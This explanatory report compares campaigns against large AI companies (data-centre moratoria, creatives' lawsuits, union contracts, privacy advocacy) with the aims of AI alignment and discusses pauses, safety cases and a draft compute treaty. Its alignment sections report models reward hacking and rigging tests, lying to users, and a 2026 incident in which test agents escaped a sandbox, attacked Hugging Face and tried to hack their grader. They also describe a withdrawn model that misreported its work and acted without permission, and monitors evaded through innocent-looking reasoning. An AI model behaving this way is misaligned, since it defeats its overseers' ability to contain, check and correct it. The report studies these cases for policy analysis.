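# Campaigns against large AI companies from outside the AI safety movement, and how their aims differ from alignment

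## What alignment requires and how the campaigns can be compared with it

Several kinds of groups campaign against large artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Local residents fight the data centres that house the companies' computers, artists and writers demand consent and payment for the use of their work, unions bargain over automation, and parents sue over harm to children. Civil-rights organisations, environmental groups and churches press for other limits. The term "outside campaigns" covers any effort to restrain these companies that is not mainly about people losing control of AI systems.

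The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI, and its main concern is loss of control. Much of its work is on alignment, which means making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The outside campaigns often oppose the same companies as the AI safety movement, and whether a victory for one would help the other depends on what alignment requires.

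### Scaling and the alignment problem

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Companies set the weights by training. In pretraining, software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the company itself. Training and inference both use compute, the industry's word for computing power. Researchers measure the compute in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic.

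Scaling means making AI systems more capable by training them with more compute, data and money. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. Progress doesn't depend on scaling alone, because better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same compute.

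Engineers cannot write a goal into the model at any point in this process. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are among those who think this difficulty most severe, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and that researchers can identify some features in them but cannot say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scoring adds another problem, because a model learns whatever raises its score, and that may differ from what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model that earns points when tests pass may learn to rig the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Scher and colleagues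 list it, along with lying to users, among the faults that developers have tried and failed to remove.

People can notice such faults in a weak model and retrain it. Alignment advocates fear a model that does work people can't check and that can resist correction. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and their estimates have no track record to support them. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

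### The Hugging Face incident

The usual example of misalignment with real consequences is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing many AI agents, which are models that act over many steps and use software tools, inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and that they tried to hack the grader that scored them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs a competitor and has an interest in how the public sees OpenAI, though he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

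He worried that within six to twelve months, a stronger swarm behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

The timing of the harm matters most when comparing campaigns. The harm came from a company's own testing and involved no customer's use of a product, so a rule that applies only when a company sells or releases a model would not have covered it. OpenAI has reported other trouble at the same stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

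### Technical work on what models pursue

People worried about alignment ask for four kinds of mitigations, meaning rules, practices or technical measures intended to reduce a harm from AI. The most direct is technical research on how to shape what models pursue and how to check whether that worked.

OpenAI's post of 29 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, gives an example of such work in reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommended that developers clean their training tasks so that a model never earns reward for cheating, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also advised developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Finally,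 it recommended that automated graders not see the model's written step-by-step reasoning. If the score depended on that reasoning, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

Checks like these can catch problems before release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected the details in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The case shows that a newer model in a series can be less aligned than an older one. But tests can reveal only the problems they measure, as OpenAI had found in July with its long-running model.

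Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in his own name, argues in his March 2026 essay on restraint that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so AI systems will have to do much of the work. He considers making those systems trustworthy enough to do it one of the most urgent tasks. Even then the research takes time, so he connects it to the pace of AI development.

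### Independent testing and safety cases

A developer that finds a fault in its own model still decides whether to go ahead. Alignment advocates therefore want outside tests and want the developer to bear the burden of proof. That proof usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to frontier models, focusing mainly on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work.

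Carlsmith argues that a company taking on a risk of killing everyone should produce a safety case at least as detailed as those that regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight. He wants the law to forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. Company practice falls well short of this. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By November it was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, but the reviewers it named are its own advisory group and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

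The stage at which checks apply has been shifting. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development only for those with "Critical" capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models but only some internal uses. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further with five principles for legislation, which the Japanese outlet Mynavi News describes in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under these principles, companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally. Government bodies or licensed third parties would carry out tests and audits, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.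 Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts it will be effective. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and he expects that a company could game the requirement if it wanted to. He also reports that evaluators already working inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

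### Security, monitoring and AI that does AI research

The Hugging Face incident made security inside the companies an alignment question as well as a commercial one. A company has to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights and keep the model from reaching systems it should not access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activity, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, so a company under competitive pressure might prefer to do less.

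Internal use carries a special risk when companies use AI for AI research. If a model helps to build a better model, which then helps to build the next, AI could advance faster than people can follow. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) reports a post in which OpenAI said that the fully autonomous form was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was referring to AI that speeds up human researchers, while OpenAI was referring to AI that replaces them.

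Amodei's remedy is a legally required waiting period. A developer whose new model is much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it shaped its successor. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for security and safety research. It also chose to delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve alignment and the protection of its weights.

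### Slowing or stopping, with verification

All of the measures above take time, and competition limits how much time a company has. Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or halting work on more capable AI. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single actor from collective restraint. A company with a lead can use it for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts, and if a company drops out, its rivals still run the risks it wanted to avoid. For example, News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

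Carlsmith thinks many people may be too gloomy in assuming that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task), 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival holds back. Each side has reason to do what it expects the other to do, so trust and verification could move both to the safer outcome. The figures are invented, and the logic fails if one government does not believe in the risk at all.

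Proposals for a verified limit usually start from compute, because chips are physical objects and few firms make them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a global moratorium, a temporary legal halt, and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed MIRI draft of 2025 would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

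To enforce the limit, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside monitored sites. A rough calculation supports this number. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the monitored threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited one.

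*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that under a cap on compute alone, progress would continue through data and algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore also bans some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Checking what researchers think about is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks, including lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of the American lead. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

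OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is much looser. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. AI abilities would be measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and by other tests. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), notes that the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

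### Disagreement among alignment advocates

People who agree that alignment is unsolved still disagree about what to do. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable response and say it might have to last decades. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can build AI safely. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues while companies take the time to align and safeguard their models.

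Mowshowitz has questioned Amodei's use of the word "undesirable". If Amodei objects to a pause only because rivals would continue, a verified agreement among all of them would remove the objection. If he would reject even a pause that bound everyone, his case depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be developed safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that confidence in the essay.

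Carlsmith takes a middle position. He wants governments to be able to stop development when safety requires it, but he disagrees with those who would give up technical work to campaign for a halt. He also considers the harm of delay. He roughly estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is perhaps 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, he calculates that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks each added year could easily achieve this for some years, but doubts that this would continue for decades.

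How much an outside campaign's aims differ from alignment therefore depends on whose view of alignment is used. On MIRI's view, a lasting, worldwide cut in training or capability research is good whatever the motive, and Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt without fearing misalignment. On Amodei's view, delay is worthwhile when developers use it for alignment work and outsiders can check that they did. His view that a lead over autocracies makes pacing possible, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026), suggests that delay in one democratic country alone might do harm.

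### Why the outside campaigns are several coalitions

Political science has terms for describing groups that want similar things for different reasons. The American political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, and later refined it with Hank Jenkins-Smith, to explain long policy disputes. It sorts beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature and values, such as the relative weight of liberty and equality. They apply to every policy area and rarely change. Policy core beliefs are about one policy area. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts most, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. Secondary beliefs are about the means, such as a rule's wording or an agency's budget, and people give these up most easily.

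An advocacy coalition is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate over years to change policy. Actors don't form a coalition just by having a common opponent or by agreeing on a single bill, which may reflect only a shared secondary belief.

By this test, the outside campaigns form several coalitions. Residents who oppose a data centre are typically concerned about land, water and electricity. Illustrators object to the taking of their work without permission, unions to the employer's power over the job, and parents to the design of products that children use. These groups see different problems with different causes, so they seek different remedies. They may share deep core beliefs, such as a distrust of concentrated wealth, but so do many groups that never work together. The test might also split the AI safety movement, since MIRI and Anthropic's leadership agree on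 the danger but disagree on whether anyone should be building frontier models now.

### Five questions for comparing demands

The campaigns should be judged first by their own aims, and doing little for alignment doesn't make a demand worse. Five questions, written for this report, are useful for assessing what a demand would do for alignment.

1. What harm does the measure target? A rule aimed at air pollution or unpaid copying may still slow AI development, but its supporters will design it around their own concern.
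2. At what stage does it act: training, internal deployment, release or use? The Hugging Face incident is the test case here, because it happened before any release.
3. What does it limit? It might be compute, data, research, a particular use, or only the price that a company pays to carry on.
4. What would satisfy its backers? Some demands end with a payment or a redesigned product. The public statement against superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 set other conditions: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.
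5. Does it hold if the developer moves elsewhere? Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The same questions can be asked about Amodei's waiting period, a measure that is about alignment from the start. It targets loss of control and applies during internal deployment. It limits the use of a new model in AI research but not the amount of compute. Its backers would be satisfied once people had had 60 to 90 days to study the model, or longer if the regulator extended the wait. It would not bind a developer in a country without such a law.

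## The dispute over whether other movements would limit scaling

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without thinking it through. She pointed out that many people outside the AI safety movement also have a stake and could act themselves. They wouldn't need to understand AI well, because clumsy rules and public dislike tend to slow an activity even when they are poorly aimed. She gave the example of genetic engineering, which was held back by public dislike even though few of the people who disliked it knew how it worked. Grace tentatively expected broad efforts to slow AI-related activities to have a similar effect.

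Readers debated the essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI safety movement. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who believes nobody can make very advanced AI safe in the long run, commented that movements for ethics and inclusion, digital democracy and privacy already opposed the corporate scaling of AI. They had reached that position without any argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ellen thought working with them might not be much harder than investing in technical safety research. Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, disagreed.

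### Shulman's argument

Shulman's case can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A movement mainly demands remedies that fit the harm it believes in.
2. A limit on the size of models does not fit privacy violations or discrimination. A small model can also expose personal data or treat applicants unfairly, so policymakers would not see why the remedy followed from the complaint.
3. Such a limit is also very hard to win. Shulman's example was a ban on spending $10 billion rather than $10 million on the chips for a model.
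4. A movement that thinks AI takeover is nonsense won't spend its influence on preventing it, and may oppose measures that other people propose for that purpose. Shulman said this was already happening at times.

He concluded that these movements would win more rules like the European Union's privacy regulations but would not limit scaling. He was especially doubtful about China, where campaigns for privacy and digital democracy had achieved little.

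His own strategy was to produce better evidence of the danger. If the risk of AI killing or subjugating people is large, he argued, a scientific consensus that it is large would bring a far stronger response than any concern about privacy. If the risk is small, nobody will be able to show that it is large, and it will matter less to policy. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were temporary, but they give his argument some support because they followed misbehaviour by the company's own models rather than a campaign about privacy or jobs.

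The premises are about what movements ask for. To show that these demands would leave scaling unaffected, Shulman also needs the claim that companies can meet them and carry on. He defended this claim in the case of data, arguing that a developer barred from using published work could still train on AI-generated text or on data that people hand over when they accept a web service's terms.

Commenters also disagreed about how much public feeling matters. Shulman thought that the public feared AI less than climate change or nuclear war, and that fossil fuel production and nuclear arsenals had continued despite those fears. Another commenter replied that governments had slowed genetically modified crops, even though the public worried less about them than about climate change. Restricting a new product costs little at first, whereas the whole economy already runs on fossil fuels. If that explains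 the difference, AI will become harder to restrict as more businesses depend on it.

Some people doubted that a cap on spending was the right measure. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, guessed that banning training runs above $10 million would bring AGI slightly sooner, because researchers would turn from scaling to better algorithms. Someone else expected little effect, since most research groups already had enough compute to make dangerous progress on algorithms. The MIRI draft treaty's ban on some research is meant to prevent such progress, but it would be even harder to get a privacy campaign to support that ban.

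### Ellen's reply

Ellen said Shulman's description matched none of the movements he was in touch with. According to him, AI ethics groups wanted to stop Western corporations from using AI to gather power while shutting marginalised communities out of decisions. Digital democracy groups wanted modest AI tools that help people reach agreement but leave the decisions to them. Advocates of data ownership wanted more than existing European law provided and objected to companies training models on their data without permission.

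He also gave examples of opposition to scaling itself. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which gave reasons not to scale up language models quickly. Another paper, "How AI Fails Us", opposed concentrating money and decision-making in a small group of engineers pursuing general intelligence. The economist Glen Weyl had written that the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, were allies in limiting the race for massive investment in AI, but probably adversaries in efforts to reduce Silicon Valley's social power.

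Shulman accepted that some of these leaders disliked scaling, but he didn't think it was their core concern. He expected them to choose a feasible measure against a harm they believed in over a difficult one against a harm they thought imaginary. He noted that privacy groups had never prioritized banning computers. He thought worries about automation and concentrated power led more naturally to paying creators, a universal basic income, new voting systems or open-source AI. Open-source AI could make frontier models harder to control, because a developer can't recall a model once anyone can download it.

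Shulman also quoted posts in which Gebru treated talk of an AGI apocalypse as a distraction that shielded companies from accountability. Ellen conceded that some of Shulman's readings were fair and that the technologist Jaron Lanier, whom he had cited as an ally, seemed to dismiss AGI altogether. But he read Gebru as doubting the science-fiction descriptions of AGI and the motives of the people involved, rather than claiming that AGI was impossible.

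Ellen's examples show that opposition to scaling existed outside the AI safety movement, but they are mostly statements by academics and writers. Shulman's claim was about what organised groups would insist on in a negotiation, which more quotations from either side couldn't have settled.

This reflected a disagreement about alignment research. Shulman valued interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, partly because it might produce the evidence governments would need before imposing a moratorium, for example by catching a model plotting against people. Ellen replied that companies were using interpretability to make scaling look responsible. Ellen and his collaborator Forrest Landry argue that every alignment method is a form of error correction, and that no error correction can keep up with all the effects of an AGI on the world around it. If they are right, only restriction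 helps, and anyone willing to restrict AI companies is worth supporting. Amodei's plan for pacing assumes that they are wrong, because it relies on extra time producing better alignment.

### Evidence from privacy advocacy

Ellen responded to Shulman's point about the record of privacy campaigns by asking Koen Holtman to comment. Holtman is an alignment researcher who says he is not part of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the AI safety movement grew. He had campaigned for internet privacy in the 1990s and had followed the field since.

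In his account, campaigners had failed to stop large companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting its use. Their demands for fairness and explainability had entered European privacy law, Californian legislation and the then-forthcoming EU AI Act. They had also influenced research, for example by prompting computer scientists to work out what it means for a model to be fair.

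He largely agreed with Shulman on the main question. He wrote that, to a first approximation, digital rights campaigners care much more about what a model does and how its use affects society than about its size. He didn't regard them as natural allies for a simple ban on models above a certain size, but he expected them to support work on designing better-aligned models and more funding for such research. He added that they would probably call the debate about slowing AI research misguided and ask how to change the direction of the research. Ellen had expected advocates of privacy and data ownership to oppose training on personal data in a way that would restrict scaling, but he accepted the correction.

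This was one insider's impression of one movement, not direct evidence about artists, unions or people living near data centres. But Ellen himself had chosen this insider, whose account contradicted Ellen's position on the disputed point.

Changing the direction of AI can still keep a product off the market. Holtman has described how this could happen under European safety standards, which he helped to write as a member of the committee supporting the AI Act. If the experts on such a committee can't agree on any way to verify that a type of system is safe enough, the standard gives that type of system no way to comply. A company that had to meet the standard could then never sell the system in the EU or let EU residents use it over the internet. The Act offers some other ways to comply, but Holtman says that all of them involve expert scrutiny.

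A rule of this kind doesn't require a limit on size or agreement about extinction. But it applies only when a company puts a system on the market, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Another commenter on Grace's essay suggested that transparency rules for automated decisions could serve both groups by making unfairness easier to show and increasing the demand for interpretability. Those rules would also change the direction of development without limiting scaling.

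### Lawsuits and the four restrictions

In September 2023 Ellen used his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask AI safety funders to pay for lawsuits by creatives, his term for artists, writers and others whose work companies had used to train models. By then creatives had filed six class actions in the United States and none in the EU, where he thought the law was more favourable to them.

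Ellen preferred lawsuits because they enforce existing laws, while new legislation might take a year or two. Lobbyists can also weaken a bill before it passes, whereas a company that is sued can only defend itself. Because a court considers whether specific people were harmed in specific ways, artists and AI safety researchers could support the same case without agreeing about extinction risk. He contrasted this with a global pause, which many governments would have to accept, and noted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken from 1946 to 1968 even though people could see pictures of the bombs going off.

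He hoped that the creatives' suits would become a template for cases about labour, unsafe products and pollution. His short post *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* sets out the full scheme. It lists four things that companies need to scale AI: data, work, uses and hardware. Different communities would restrict each of them in parallel, and each restriction would eventually become a ban. The table combines the post with the funding proposal.

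| What scaling needs | Action now | Ban in the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lawsuits by creatives and privacy advocates | No machine takes in data from people, or from the spaces they are in, without their express consent |
| Work | Union contracts that protect workers from having to use AI | No machine learns more than one job, and it learns that one only with the workers' consent |
| Uses | Auditors with the power to block unsafe products | No machine acts where people live unless local people have tested it and can steer it |
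| Hardware | Enforcement of environmental law against polluting compute | No machine processes more than the data that people have selected for a limited purpose |

The communities could limit scaling without a common plan. A company needs all four inputs, so a tight enough limit on any one would hold back scaling, and weaker limits on several would make it more expensive. But companies can weaken this effect by finding substitutes. One reader of the funding proposal asked about new research on training language models. Ellen thought the research meant that a developer could build a pretty good chatbot from licensed textbooks, though he doubted that such a model could match ChatGPT's range.

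The second and third columns are also far apart. A ban on machines that learn more than one job would outlaw general-purpose models, including those already in use. A ban on excess hardware could limit training as strictly as the MIRI draft does, but the post gives no number and no way to check compliance. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* says the communities "can work towards" the bans but names no union or artists' group that has asked for them. Shulman's argument implies that most such groups would stop at the second column.

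### The targeting objection

A commenter on the funding proposal called these legal routes poorly targeted, most clearly on energy. An AI system that runs on geothermal or nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal, and a unit of coal power used for training pollutes no more than the same unit used at home. An environmental campaign could therefore achieve all its emissions goals without making AI any less dangerous. Ellen agreed about the power source but replied that environmentalists would also object to chemical pollution and to the damage done by mining and hardware manufacturing, harms that clean electricity doesn't remove.

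The same commenter thought that labour law would do little to constrain AI companies, because they pay their researchers well and can hire people who aren't worried about extinction. Ellen pointed out that the underpaid data workers whom the companies employ through contractors far outnumber the researchers, and that whistleblowers could turn the public against a company.

The commenter also argued that laws which compensate people after a harm are poorly suited to AI that might suddenly become more dangerous, especially during development. Ellen replied that this made sense only to people who thought such a sudden change was likely, and he did not. His answer has looked weaker since the Hugging Face incident.

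Someone else objected that the plaintiffs might accept a settlement that would not reduce the risk of extinction, such as royalties for artists or a basic income for workers who lost their jobs. Ellen replied that creatives want companies to ask for consent, and that the ones he spoke to did not want large models regurgitating their work at all. The critic hoped that the lawsuits would slow the companies down but doubted that courts would decide them in time. He or she wanted additional money to go to a campaign for a global moratorium.

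### What each view predicts

If Shulman is right, campaigns can be expected to settle for remedies that fit their own complaints. Residents would drop their opposition to a data centre in return for cleaner power, lower bills or a different site. Artists would license their work, and unions would sign contracts that govern AI in the workplace, whatever the size of the models. When AI safety groups propose limits on frontier training, some of these campaigns would decline to support them or would object. A campaign that rejected a good offer on its own issue and held out for a limit on training would be evidence against his view.

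Ellen's view predicts such refusals, and predicts that demands will grow from a single site or book to scaling as a whole. He could be wrong about that and still be right that the campaigns slow AI down, if enough small restrictions make data, chips or electricity so scarce that frontier developers train smaller models or train them later. If developers instead buy licences, move to another region and keep to their schedule, the targeting objection holds.

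Holtman's testimony, by contrast, suggests that civil-rights and privacy groups would probably win rules on particular uses, transparency and perhaps money for research, but show little interest in model size. These gains could help alignment without slowing AI development if the rules require companies to show how a system behaves and the checks begin before release.

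## Halting the construction of data centres

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, which companies use to store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models. The campaign against new data centres could limit compute whether or not its members care about AI, which makes it the most likely of the outside campaigns to slow scaling. A data centre's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw. One megawatt (MW) supplies several hundred American homes, and the largest AI sites need about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

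### Who campaigns and why

Most campaigns start with a single proposed site. In 2025 a developer sought a zoning exemption in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000 people, for a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the planning commission's meetings normally drew about three people, but hundreds came to the meeting on the data centre. More than a hundred spoke against the plan, and the session ran past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and others wanted the area to stay rural. The township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew.

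Other campaigns come from the environmental justice movement, which opposes the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white neighbourhoods. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to data centres back to Memphis, Tennessee. Black-led groups there, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Activists in this tradition want cleaner air and a say in whether companies build near them.

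In June 2026 the environmental group Food & Water Watch organised a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building data centres until adequate regulations are in place. More than 500 organisations signed it, including Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and the Center for Constitutional Rights. The groups launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition on the same day. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the signatories were mainly concerned about fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices. They also mentioned lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organising director, said the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, which leaves open the possibility that no conditions would satisfy her.

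The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, has a more limited aim. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a pause with a fixed end, during which states, local governments and utility regulators would write rules. The institute wants the pause to be national because one new data centre can raise bills across a utility's whole region, and because a developer turned away by one town can go to the next. It also wants a clause to stop federal law overriding stricter local rules. The left is divided over these proposals, since the building trades unions oppose bans that would cost their members work.

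### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a federal moratorium bill on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with the same operative sections on 24 June. The sponsors called the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office. Their concerns therefore went beyond water and electricity. The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out, the public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, executives' predictions about job losses, and the electricity use of a planned data centre in Louisiana.

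The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site qualifies if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 MW and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Connected sites under common control count as a single site, so a company could not avoid the ban by dividing a campus into small buildings. The ban would also stop projects already under construction. The bill does not define "upgrading" either. If courts read it to include swapping old chips for faster ones, companies would lose an easy way to get more compute from their existing buildings.

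Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that ensure three things:

- **Product approval.** The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- **Shared gains.** Workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
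- **Conditions on future data centres.** They do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

Product approval is the only condition that concerns how AI systems behave, and the closest to what alignment advocates want, but it applies at release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a law that fully met this condition might not have covered that incident. The conditions on workers deal with the economic effects of AI, and the rest deal with the data centres themselves.

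The new laws would have to end the moratorium expressly, but a later Congress could also repeal it without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind its successors. The conditions would still give several different groups a reason to defend the moratorium until they got what they wanted.

To address relocation, the bill would also prohibit exporting computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first.

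When Sanders introduced the bill, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

### State and local restrictions

States have gone further than Congress. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, which TechBullion described as a ban on sites of 20 MW or more until November 2027. The state House voted 115 to 29 against exempting particular projects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

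On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order imposing the first statewide moratorium to take effect. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) describes a one-year halt on data centres that use 50 MW or more, while officials work out "consistent standards" for responsible development. In February two state senators had proposed a three-year pause, arguing that the growth of data centres conflicted with the state's climate commitments.

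In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had offered incentives to attract data centres, paused all new connections between data centres and the power grid during an energy audit. The pause doesn't cover construction, so a developer that generates its own power on site might avoid it. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that data centres already use 8 percent of the state's electricity. They write for More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet that favours restrictions.

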